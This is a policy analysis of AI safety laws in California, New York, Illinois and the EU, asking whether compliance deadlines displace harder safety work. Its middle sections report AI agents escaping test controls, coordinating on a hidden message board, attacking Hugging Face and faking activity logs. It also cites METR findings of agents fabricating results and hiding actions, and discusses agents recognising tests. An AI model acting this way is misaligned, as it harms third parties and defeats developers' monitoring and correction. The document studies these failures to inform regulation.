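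This changes what the multitask model predicts. A duty to do a fixed amount of work that is easy to document affects only companies that were doing less than that. A developer that already had a framework, published reports on its models and tested for dangerous capabilities had few gaps to fill, so the law would have taken little effort away from other work and brought little new money. On this evidence, both the harm and the benefit at the leading developers were probably small in the first year.

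The laws should matter more for companies that hadn't already done the work. In connection with the Seoul summit, twenty companies promised to publish a policy, but several still hadn't done so eighteen months later. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Mistral, a French developer that had signed the Seoul commitments. A legal duty can make such a company publish one when a voluntary promise hasn't, if the company is large enough for the law to apply.

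### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The institute's index, published in July 2026, is the broadest outside assessment of what companies had in place as these deadlines passed. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven experts in AI and its governance then graded each company in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

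| Company | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C | C |
| Meta | C− | F | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |

The other four companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) have no published framework of their own and got an F for existential safety. OpenAI's overall score was 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the report lists its grade as C in the table and C+ in the text.

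The institute concluded that the five companies had published fuller frameworks as deadlines in the US and EU approached, but that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. For example, OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

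A threshold without a number is hard to enforce. If a company promises stronger safeguards once a model gives "meaningful" help to someone making a weapon, the company decides what counts as meaningful. But a number isn't enough. xAI scored worst of the five even though it has two of the plainest numerical thresholds. It will release a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

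The MASK benchmark compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass xAI's threshold. xAI also reserves the right to release a model when it expects the benefits to outweigh a risk identified by a benchmark. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a failed threshold to a release decision and called the thresholds effectively non-binding.

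The index uses "existential safety" to mean preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. This category includes monitoring and controlling models during internal use, research on keeping them under control, and support for outside researchers. It is about the closest the index comes to measuring difficult safety work that has no legal deadline. Every company scored lower in this category than on frameworks, or equally badly on both.

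That pattern isn't good evidence of displacement, even though displacement predicts it. The institute describes the companies as consistently weak in this area, which suggests that they were weak before the deadlines too. Controlling a highly capable AI is also much harder than writing a good framework, so a fair examiner would probably give lower marks for it even without a law. The grades also don't measure effort. One reviewer criticised relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, arguing that "detection is not prevention". That reviewer could therefore give a company with a large interpretability team a low grade even if it were spending a great deal on hard problems.

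Only Meta's overall grade improved between the two editions, and OpenAI's and xAI's fell, so fuller documents didn't bring better grades. But the institute added two indicators between editions, on safety incidents and military uses of AI, and these alone could have lowered the grades.

There are other reasons to treat the scores with caution. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and this affects the scoring in places. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey. The reviewers are independent experts who applied their own weights, so two of them could reasonably disagree about a company, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also has to assume that official company documents are accurate.

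According to the grading sheets, the institute's reviewers used OpenAI's framework from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025. They therefore seem not to have considered the documents those companies wrote for the law, which weakens the finding about fuller frameworks for those two companies. xAI's grade might not have changed much, though, because its December framework still has the same kinds of gaps.

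### Weaker promises to pause

While these documents grew, developers weakened one of the most demanding promises in them, the commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how Anthropic's earlier policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would need, and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't keep risk acceptable. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

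A law that makes companies keep their published promises could give them a reason to promise less. This looks plausible at Anthropic, whose new policy appeared less than eight weeks after California's law began to apply. But removing the pause commitment would have done little to reduce the company's legal risk, because the commitment was in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic had already separated from its legal framework. OpenAI's change came in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed the law.

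Competition is a better explanation. The companies tie their new wording to what their rivals do, and someone at Anthropic gave a similar account in a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post acknowledges that moving away from "hard commitments" would upset some people, and adds that the policy had always let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

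The episode shows a limit of these laws. In December 2025, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition grew. Less than ten weeks later, it dropped one of its own commitments for similar reasons. It published a changelog and an announcement, but it could legally have dropped the commitment quietly, because the law covers only what a company puts in its legal framework.

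### Promises that a state can enforce

Defenders of the new laws have a good argument that frameworks now have practical force. Until 2026, a company that ignored its own policy risked little more than embarrassment. Now an engineer who sees colleagues skipping a test promised in the legal framework can report a breach of the law, rather than just of company policy, and SB 53 gives whistleblowers legal protection.

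How a regulator could use this depends on the commitment. The table lists some commitments from the frameworks and how an official might check them.

| Company | Commitment | How an official could check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Compare versions on the website |
| OpenAI | Assess the framework at least once every 12 months | Ask for the assessment |
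| xAI | Release only models that answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry | Run the test again |
| Google | Release a model that has reached a threshold only after a governance body accepts the remaining risk | Ask for the decision, though Google doesn't name the body |
| OpenAI | Not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Judge whether OpenAI's view of "acceptable" was reasonable |
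| Meta | Give its Director of Alignment and Risk enough staff, money and computing power for state-of-the-art work | Compare the budget with the work, which requires expert knowledge |

The promises about documents are the easiest to enforce, so a regulator with few staff would probably start there. Enforcement could then push companies toward controls that are easy to prove are in place, even though the law demands more. The exception is xAI's test, which measures how a model behaves. An outsider could repeat it if xAI shared the questions, which it developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio.

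Meta has publicly promised its safety team sufficient resources, and a state could try to enforce that promise if, as seems likely, Meta's framework is also its legal framework. Few laws could order a company to spend a particular sum on alignment research, but a public promise of adequate resources gives the company's safety director something to cite when asking for money. However, almost any budget could pass as "sufficient" if nobody outside the company knows what the work costs.

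Companies also choose how firmly to commit themselves. Much of xAI's document describes what the company "may" do, which makes its promises hard to break. If it learns of an imminent threat of serious harm, it may notify the police, cut off the users involved or shut the system down. Google's framework commits the company more firmly to its review process, but lets it consider the safeguards on other companies' models when deciding whether its own risks are acceptable.

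A $1 million fine is small for a developer above the $500 million line, at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Steptoe also mentions the loss of public goodwill, which could cost a developer more, particularly one that sells to banks or hospitals. Whether developers take the duty seriously will probably depend on the first case in which an attorney general argues that a company broke its own framework.

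Some of the commitments have already led to work beyond the document itself. In July, Meta published the results of testing a later model for loss of control (*Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, 2026). Before Meta added safeguards, the model reached the "high risk" threshold in at least one other area, but it stayed at "moderate or lower" for loss of control. Loss of control wasn't a main risk area in Meta's 2025 framework, so the newer framework probably led to tests that Meta would otherwise have done later or not at all. However, Meta ran the tests and set the thresholds itself, and the result doesn't show whether it moved testers from other safety work.

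### What customers had to have ready

Companies that buy AI had less to do by the end of 2026 than companies that make it, and most of it was easy to demonstrate. A European retailer that uses software to rank job applicants only had to give staff some training and label any deepfakes it published, because the AI Act's rules on hiring software start later.

If the retailer also hires in Colorado, it needs its notices, explanations and human review ready for January. Before any of this, it needs an inventory of its software to tell which duties apply.

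Going by the dates alone, a customer would therefore build training first, then an inventory, then notices, and would check last whether the software ranks people fairly. Human review is the exception in Colorado, where it is due on the same day as the notices. A reviewer with the time and information to disagree with the software could catch bad rankings, but one who approves 200 decisions an hour would pass a quick inspection almost as easily.

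Starting with the literacy course and the inventory doesn't necessarily displace harder safety work. A retailer with no AI specialists has no such work to neglect, and these tasks may be the first attention it has given to AI. Similarly, some British organisations began to work on cyber security only because of the GDPR. Displacement is more plausible at a bank or insurer that already had a team checking its models for errors, if that team now has to write the notices and keep the inventory.

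## Whether agent misbehaviour falls outside the dated duties

Since 1 January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got out of an internal test and entered another company's systems, and a state official said the law didn't require a report. If the official was right, a developer that planned its safety work around California's deadline had no legal reason to prepare for an event like that.

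### Four kinds of reportable incident

A frontier developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, defines such an incident in four clauses. The names in the left column are labels, not legal terms.

| Clause | What has to happen | What it leaves out |
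|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone reaches, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is hurt | A theft that injures nobody |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Harm on a smaller scale |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt | An escape that injures nobody |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Deception that has little bearing on catastrophes |

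The catastrophe clause covers relevant kinds of agent misbehaviour, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, at 50 people harmed or $1 billion in property losses. Property includes intangible property, so stolen data could count toward the $1 billion, although lawyers would argue about its value.

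Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm, so most reports of agent misbehaviour would have to rely on it. Suppose a developer's own agent uses an employee's password to change a live server, then reports that it changed only a test copy. The agent has deceived the developer and got around a control, and nobody was testing whether it would. But a wrong setting on one server is a long way from causing 50 deaths, so the developer could reasonably decide that it needn't report the episode. The case for a report would be much stronger if the agent had used the password to switch off its monitoring system and hidden this. The statute doesn't say where the line falls between these two cases.

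The developer makes that judgement itself. Members of the public can also send reports, but they seldom know what a company's agents do on its own machines. California exempts the reports from its public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois use the same four clauses almost word for word. Besides their shorter 72-hour limit, they differ from California mainly in when the clock starts. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means a developer can't gain time by putting off the decision. The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed uses only the reasonable-belief test.

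New York also excludes falls in share value from the damage total, according to the bill on the New York State Senate site. An agent's attack that cut a listed company's market value by $2 billion but did little other damage wouldn't reach the threshold.

Illinois's yearly audit, which starts in 2028, covers only the section of the act on frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in a different section, but an auditor could still examine it indirectly by checking whether the developer followed what its own framework says about identifying incidents.

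The EU's AI Act uses the term *serious incident*. This means an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death meets the EU's definition, and some incidents meet it without any injury. The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so an agent copying a customer database might qualify. But the act has no equivalent of the American deception clause, so if an agent lied to its developer and did no damage, the episode would fall outside the EU's definition, though it might be reportable in California.

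Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU since August 2025. The code of practice asks its signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. These duties apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover an unreleased research model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking ability of several models that July, with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to use. An unreleased research model was behind most of the incident.

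The agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 of them found a message board that agents were using to communicate without permission, and that about 700 joined the attack. It also reports that agents faked parts of their activity logs. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its role public on 21 July and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident".

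At a hearing in the California Assembly on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Snow's conclusion seems right for three of the clauses. The weights and loss-of-control clauses require death or injury, and neither OpenAI nor Mission Local describes any. They also don't describe damage anywhere near $1 billion.

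It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. An agent that fakes its logs deceives the people who read them, and here those people worked for the developer. The statute exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI. Mission Local describes the law as covering only incidents outside an evaluation, which would exclude this case. If this reading of the exemption is correct, the question is whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

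OpenAI's description of the incident suggests that it might have fallen within the dated duties. The company called it a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test and did limited damage, which points the other way. Mission Local does not quote Snow explaining how the office weighed these facts, and a court could plausibly disagree with the office.

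Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that when the law passed, none of the companies had experienced anything that met the threshold lawmakers set. An analysis for the California State Assembly had described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

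One practical defence of a narrow definition is that agents often misbehave in small ways, and if developers had to report every case, state officials might miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. However, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks so that lawmakers can write better policies later. The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of evidence they would need, but the details came from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to let in. The paper concludes that California will need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

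Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed similar incidents, in which their models entered other organisations' live systems without permission. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those cases either.

### What the investigators could examine

Two staff members from METR, which tests AI models, and one from the research nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the models had behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. METR took no payment for this (METR 2026). The study did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

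Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded.

As a result, the investigators could explain a good deal about the agents but much less about the company. Testing for displacement would require knowing what OpenAI's staff saw in May, what else they were working on, and why nobody stopped the agents then. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller investigations, which would establish, among other things, which safeguards were active. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation, which could examine the company's conduct. Mission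 Local reports that members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI with little success.

### Duties that do reach agents

Other parts of SB 53 come closer to the problem than its incident definition does. One requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. If a developer made such an assessment of an unreleased model after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, it would have to send a summary even though the attack itself wasn't reportable.

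The framework must cover models that circumvent oversight and explain how the developer reviews risks before it uses a model extensively inside the company. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. These duties matter because developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*).

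These provisions have two weaknesses. The developer writes the framework that determines which assessments it makes, and a summary can cover only those assessments. The summaries are also confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer has examined its agents closely or sent the state only brief reassurances.

A dispute over OpenAI's model reports shows that a developer may not even publish what its framework appears to promise. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by releasing models without publishing the loss-of-control assessment that its legal framework provides for (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The releases included GPT-6 Astra, and none of their reports gave a tier for any of the framework's risks.

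OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category. The company said it was confident it complied with the law. An attorney general would have to decide whether the legal framework required OpenAI to publish the tiers or only to assign them. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI neglected a compliance document about the hard problem. Under the displacement view, we would expect OpenAI to finish the document and neglect the work behind it.

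Signatories to the EU's code of practice must include loss of control in their risk assessments, but they largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

Developers also study agents when no legal deadline requires it. In May 2026, METR published a report on misbehaviour by agents inside AI companies. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by fabricating results or trying to hide what they had done. The four companies helped produce this potentially embarrassing evidence before the attack on Hugging Face became public.

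After that attack, OpenAI said it would put significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning and set stricter requirements for how models behave throughout development. It also delayed training its most advanced models. Such a delay sets a company back against its competitors, so it is better evidence of a change in priorities than a promise is.

### Agents that break the rules they were given

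If a law required companies to instruct their agents properly, the companies could prove compliance by showing an inspector the instructions. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) tested how well such instructions work. The Aithos Foundation, which researches how AI systems make decisions, ran the study on LARA, its open test platform.

LARA puts an agent in a simulated business where it can read and send emails, manage customer records and make phone calls. LARA started with ten scenarios, each tied to a provision of the AI Act or the GDPR. In one, a telecoms agent handling a routine change of plan has instructions to collect lifestyle details about the customer for advertisers. In another, an executive asks an assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. The agent passes if it refuses to do the illegal part.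 A panel of AI judges reads the transcripts, and the researchers checked the legal results with a compliance lawyer.

Across 18 models, the pass rate ranged from 14% to 56%. Critics asked why a model should follow EU law if nobody had told it to, so the researchers reran the scenarios with much fuller instructions. They named the jurisdiction, told the agent to follow EU law and its maker's usage policy, quoted the relevant legal text, and gave examples of breaches, including the ones in the test.

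With the instructions, the average pass rate rose from 31% to 44%, which means they prevented roughly a fifth of the breaches. The best model reached about 70%, and no model with downloadable weights passed more than 39% of its runs. A company that relied on the instructions could show an inspector an impressive document and still have an agent that failed more than half of these scenarios.

In a second analysis, the researchers checked whether models followed their makers' usage policies. These policies forbade at least part of the conduct in every scenario, though some wording was ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.8 broke Anthropic's policy in 2% of runs, while Grok 4.3 broke xAI's in 79%. Nine of the 16 models broke their maker's rules in most runs. These rates are less reliable than the legal results because they come straight from the AI judges. Most of the policies also restrict what customers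 may do and make no promises about the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the exceptions, since each has also published a document on how its models should behave. Their models broke their makers' policies least often. No law required those documents, and the companies may have just trained their models more carefully, but the result suggests a written commitment can go along with real work on behaviour.

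A commenter objected that in these scenarios the company itself generally tells the agent to do something illegal, so the title might mislead readers into thinking that agents broke the law on their own. Another replied that the conflict is realistic, because a legal department might write the general rules while a marketing department assigns the task. Even so, the telecoms agent had two contradictory instructions and followed the wrong one, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face did something nobody had asked for. The pass rates are therefore good evidence that written rules control agents poorly, but they don't measure how often agents go beyond their instructions.

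In the telecoms scenario, the company can be liable under the GDPR for collecting the lifestyle data whatever it wrote in the agent's instructions, because the duty concerns the result. That duty has applied since 2018, so a company using agents in Europe already has a legal reason to stop some kinds of agent misbehaviour, even though no deadline mentions agents.

### Whether developers neglected the hard work

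The claim that deadlines displace work on agent misbehaviour has three parts that need different evidence: the law doesn't require this work, developers do less of it than they otherwise would, and deadlines are the reason.

The legal claim has the most support, but it is only partly true. The state laws cover agents through the frameworks and summaries, but they set no standard for how well oversight must work, and California didn't require a report of the most serious publicly known case.

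Evidence on whether developers neglect the work is mixed, and comes mostly from statements by companies and their staff. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling far more capable AI, wrote on leaving in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local, which suggests that many insiders think safety work isn't keeping up. The METR report and OpenAI's response to the attack are evidence against neglect.

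Staffing and computing figures from before and after January 2026 would be better evidence. Counts of research papers would be a poor substitute, since a company that becomes more secretive could publish less without doing less research. Even a growing budget could be too small if agents become more capable faster than the company learns to control them, so a developer's claim to be doing more than ever and its critics' claim that it is falling behind could both be true.

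There is little direct evidence that compliance deadlines took researchers away from other work. Leike's complaint came before any of the dated AI duties applied, and it blamed the priority given to products. The first deadlines probably diverted few researchers, since the largest developers already had most of what the laws required. The Midas Project also alleges that OpenAI left some of the paperwork undone, which fits badly with the idea that paperwork caused a staff shortage.

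OpenAI published its legal framework on 28 May 2026, and one of its teams noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity late that month. The timing doesn't establish that compliance work drew attention away from the agents, because nobody has shown that the people who wrote the framework would otherwise have been watching them. OpenAI says the significance of those early signs wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled the first security response in July. That is a failure to pass on information, and it could happen in a company with no compliance work.

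Deadlines could still have had an effect through the reporting process. A developer preparing for SB 53 has to decide which events its staff should escalate, and the easiest way is to turn the statute's four clauses into a checklist. An engineer who saw an agent using the internet without permission, with nobody hurt and no sign of a catastrophe, would tick "no" four times and might go back to other work without escalating it. There is no evidence that OpenAI used such a checklist. Bonta's investigators could find out by asking for the company's escalation rules and comparing them with what its staff saw in May.

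## How deadlines can be written to reach harder problems

If engineers use a statute's clauses to decide what to escalate, lawmakers can change those decisions by rewriting the clauses. Lawmakers can also change what a company has to show, when it has to show it, and who checks. Each of the five designs below makes one or more of these changes. Regulators have used some of these designs for decades on cars and company accounts, but most of the AI versions are new or still only proposals.

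### A measured result by a fixed date

In 1970 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides a year later. Carmakers didn't yet have the technology to do this. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) uses the term *technology forcing* for standards that can't be met with existing technology. Congress set the limits and let carmakers choose how to meet them. Officials would measure the exhaust, so a carmaker couldn't comply by writing a policy.

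The Environmental Protection Agency extended the deadlines by a year in 1973, and further delays followed. In 1977 Congress moved the final limits to 1980 and 1981 and loosened the one for nitrogen oxides. But weaker interim limits still applied, and they were strict enough that most 1975 cars had a *catalytic converter*, which turns harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones. By contrast, when the EU postponed its high-risk AI rules, it set no weaker interim rules.

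General Motors and Ford responded by investing heavily in research, according to a 2008 book quoted in *Regulator credibility*. The same passage cites *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005), which suggests that Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that regulators would enforce the act. A company that expects a regulator to back down has less reason to start difficult research than to start paperwork, since it can always do the paperwork late.

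Over the longer run, the standards worked well. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues show in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that emissions per mile from new American vehicles have fallen by more than 99% since standards began in 1967. California helped because it could set stricter limits than the federal ones. Resilience's *How California's war on smog* (2026) calls the state's early use of that power a major reason catalytic converters are now standard.

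Technology forcing can also be too demanding. In 1990 California required carmakers to start selling zero-emission vehicles, and it had to scale the rule back when they couldn't build them at a reasonable price. Companies can still cheat when a rule measures results. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during the tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

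In the multitask model, this design puts the legal requirement on e2, the hard work, instead of on e1, the easily evidenced work. If g is 0.5 and a1 is 1.5, a company left to itself would choose 1.33 units of easily evidenced work and 0.33 of hard work. If the law requires one unit of hard work, the company cuts its easily evidenced work to 1 unit.

Whether this could work for AI agents depends on finding something to measure. The most obvious measure is how often an agent breaks its instructions in simulated jobs, but it is much worse than measuring car exhaust. Cars of the same model behave alike and the exhaust test resembles ordinary driving, while an agent meets new situations every day. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect emissions tests, but a capable agent may notice that a job is simulated without anybody having programmed it to. A legal limit on misbehaviour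 in simulated jobs would therefore reward developers whose agents are good at spotting tests, along with those whose agents are safe.

The safeguards around an agent are easier to measure. For example, a regulator could require developers to notice unauthorised activity within an hour, and test this by planting 50 fake cases in a month of real logs. If the monitors catch all 50, the regulator can be fairly sure that they miss fewer than 6% of similar cases. The fake cases would cover only what somebody thought of in advance, and agents that fake their logs might do something nobody anticipated. Even so, failing the test would clearly show that a monitor is inadequate, so the test is usable as a legal standard today. No equally good measure exists for why agents misbehave, or for whether they will stop.

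### Disclosure first, audits later

Starting in 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A company that crosses the legal thresholds later has 90 days to start. In its first year a company can still promise more in its documents than it does, but it knows that an auditor will later compare those documents with its practices.

The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer may protect its secrets, for instance by requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises without copying them. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain each material deviation and recommend improvements.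 The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Checking whether a head of safety has authority goes further than most paperwork duties, because a signed job description doesn't show it. An auditor could ask when the head of safety last delayed a release and what happened next. But the auditor's main question would still be whether the developer complied with the act, and a developer could comply fully while its agents behaved badly.

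Two California bills proposed similar designs on different timetables. The vetoed SB 1047 would have begun yearly audits on 1 January 2026, according to the bill record at LegiPlex. An early version of SB 53 set them for 2030, but its sponsors dropped them in response to opposition, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The later date apparently did not make the audits easier to pass, at least in 2025.

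The greatest practical doubt is whether there will be enough auditors. Latham & Watkins expects few to be available at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Auditors and developers cannot have a financial interest in each other, which would probably rule out many former employees who still hold shares in a developer.

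Illinois could reduce the peak demand for auditors by letting developers' audit years start in different months. Suppose ten developers each need six auditors for three months. That is 180 person-months of work, or only 15 people employed all year. But if all ten audits start in January 2028, the industry needs 60 people at once. Sarbanes-Oxley's first control audits strained accounting firms partly because companies all needed them in the same season.

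California is working on the supply of auditors. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to write the criteria for designating *independent verification organisations*, auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls them "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, set a deadline of 1 January 2028. Nine days after signing it, Newsom moved the deadline up to 1 May 2027 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), eight months before the Illinois audits begin.

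SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire such an organisation. A developer may pay one at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm done by an AI system, an audit of the system to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. That gives developers a reason to buy an audit, but also to look for an undemanding auditor. The agency can suspend organisations that break the standards or misstate their findings, but only if it learns that they have done so.

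A weak audit could do more harm than no audit, because customers and managers who are reassured by a report of substantial compliance may stop asking about the agents. Investors similarly read clean control reports from companies whose accounts later proved wrong. The law firm Skadden suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the first compulsory one. A trial would be more useful if the auditors were allowed to give a failing result.

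### Duties that start with an event

Some deadlines depend on an event instead of a fixed date. All three state laws require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so the developer sets its own deadline by choosing when to release. Lawmakers could also tie duties to a model's capabilities, for example by requiring stronger containment as soon as a model can break into well-defended computer systems on its own.

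Under a duty of this kind, a model can't go ahead until its safeguards are ready, so the product managers need the safety work finished as much as anyone does, and they may lend people to it. In the multitask model, a2 rises sharply when the danger appears. With a fixed deadline such as 1 January, by contrast, the product team can release its model while the safety team finishes its documents.

The best evidence comes from a voluntary case. In August 2026 OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a threshold where it could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said that raising its security standards had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Meeting a filing date rarely takes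 that much work or causes such delays. However, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier, so the threshold may not have been the main reason for the pause.

The weakness is that the developer usually runs the test that would trigger the duty. A company that tests lightly may never discover that its model has crossed the threshold, and can honestly say it found no such evidence. Some important thresholds are also vague, such as Google's definition of stealth. It would be better to test on a fixed schedule and let the results trigger the safeguards. For example, an outsider might test each model every three months during training, and a bad result would bring in the stricter rules at once.

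Companies also need warning, because a firm that learns of a new containment requirement only when it takes effect must either stop work or break the law. The EU faced a version of this problem when it considered having its high-risk rules take effect after a decision that the standards were ready, and it chose fixed dates instead. Capability triggers are easier to plan for if the law describes the required safeguards in advance, so that a developer can build them before its model reaches the trigger.

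### Reporting more incidents

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and protect against them throughout development. OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

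That definition closely fits the attack on Hugging Face. But unless another organisation's secrets were at risk, it wouldn't cover an agent that switched off its own developer's monitoring, or one that altered a live server and lied about it. A regulator would learn the most from those episodes about whether a developer controls its agents.

California's legislative session was in its last days, and neither Newsom's office nor Senator Wiener's had commented on the request. The definition was still unchanged on 18 September, when Newsom issued an order asking the same state agency for advice on amending the law. He asked about widening the reportable incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones. He also asked about placing auditors in developers' offices to verify frameworks and risk assessments, and about requiring a regularly tested emergency "kill switch".

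The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and power for the state to order an immediate shutdown. The state would also set baseline standards instead of leaving companies to write their own. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation.

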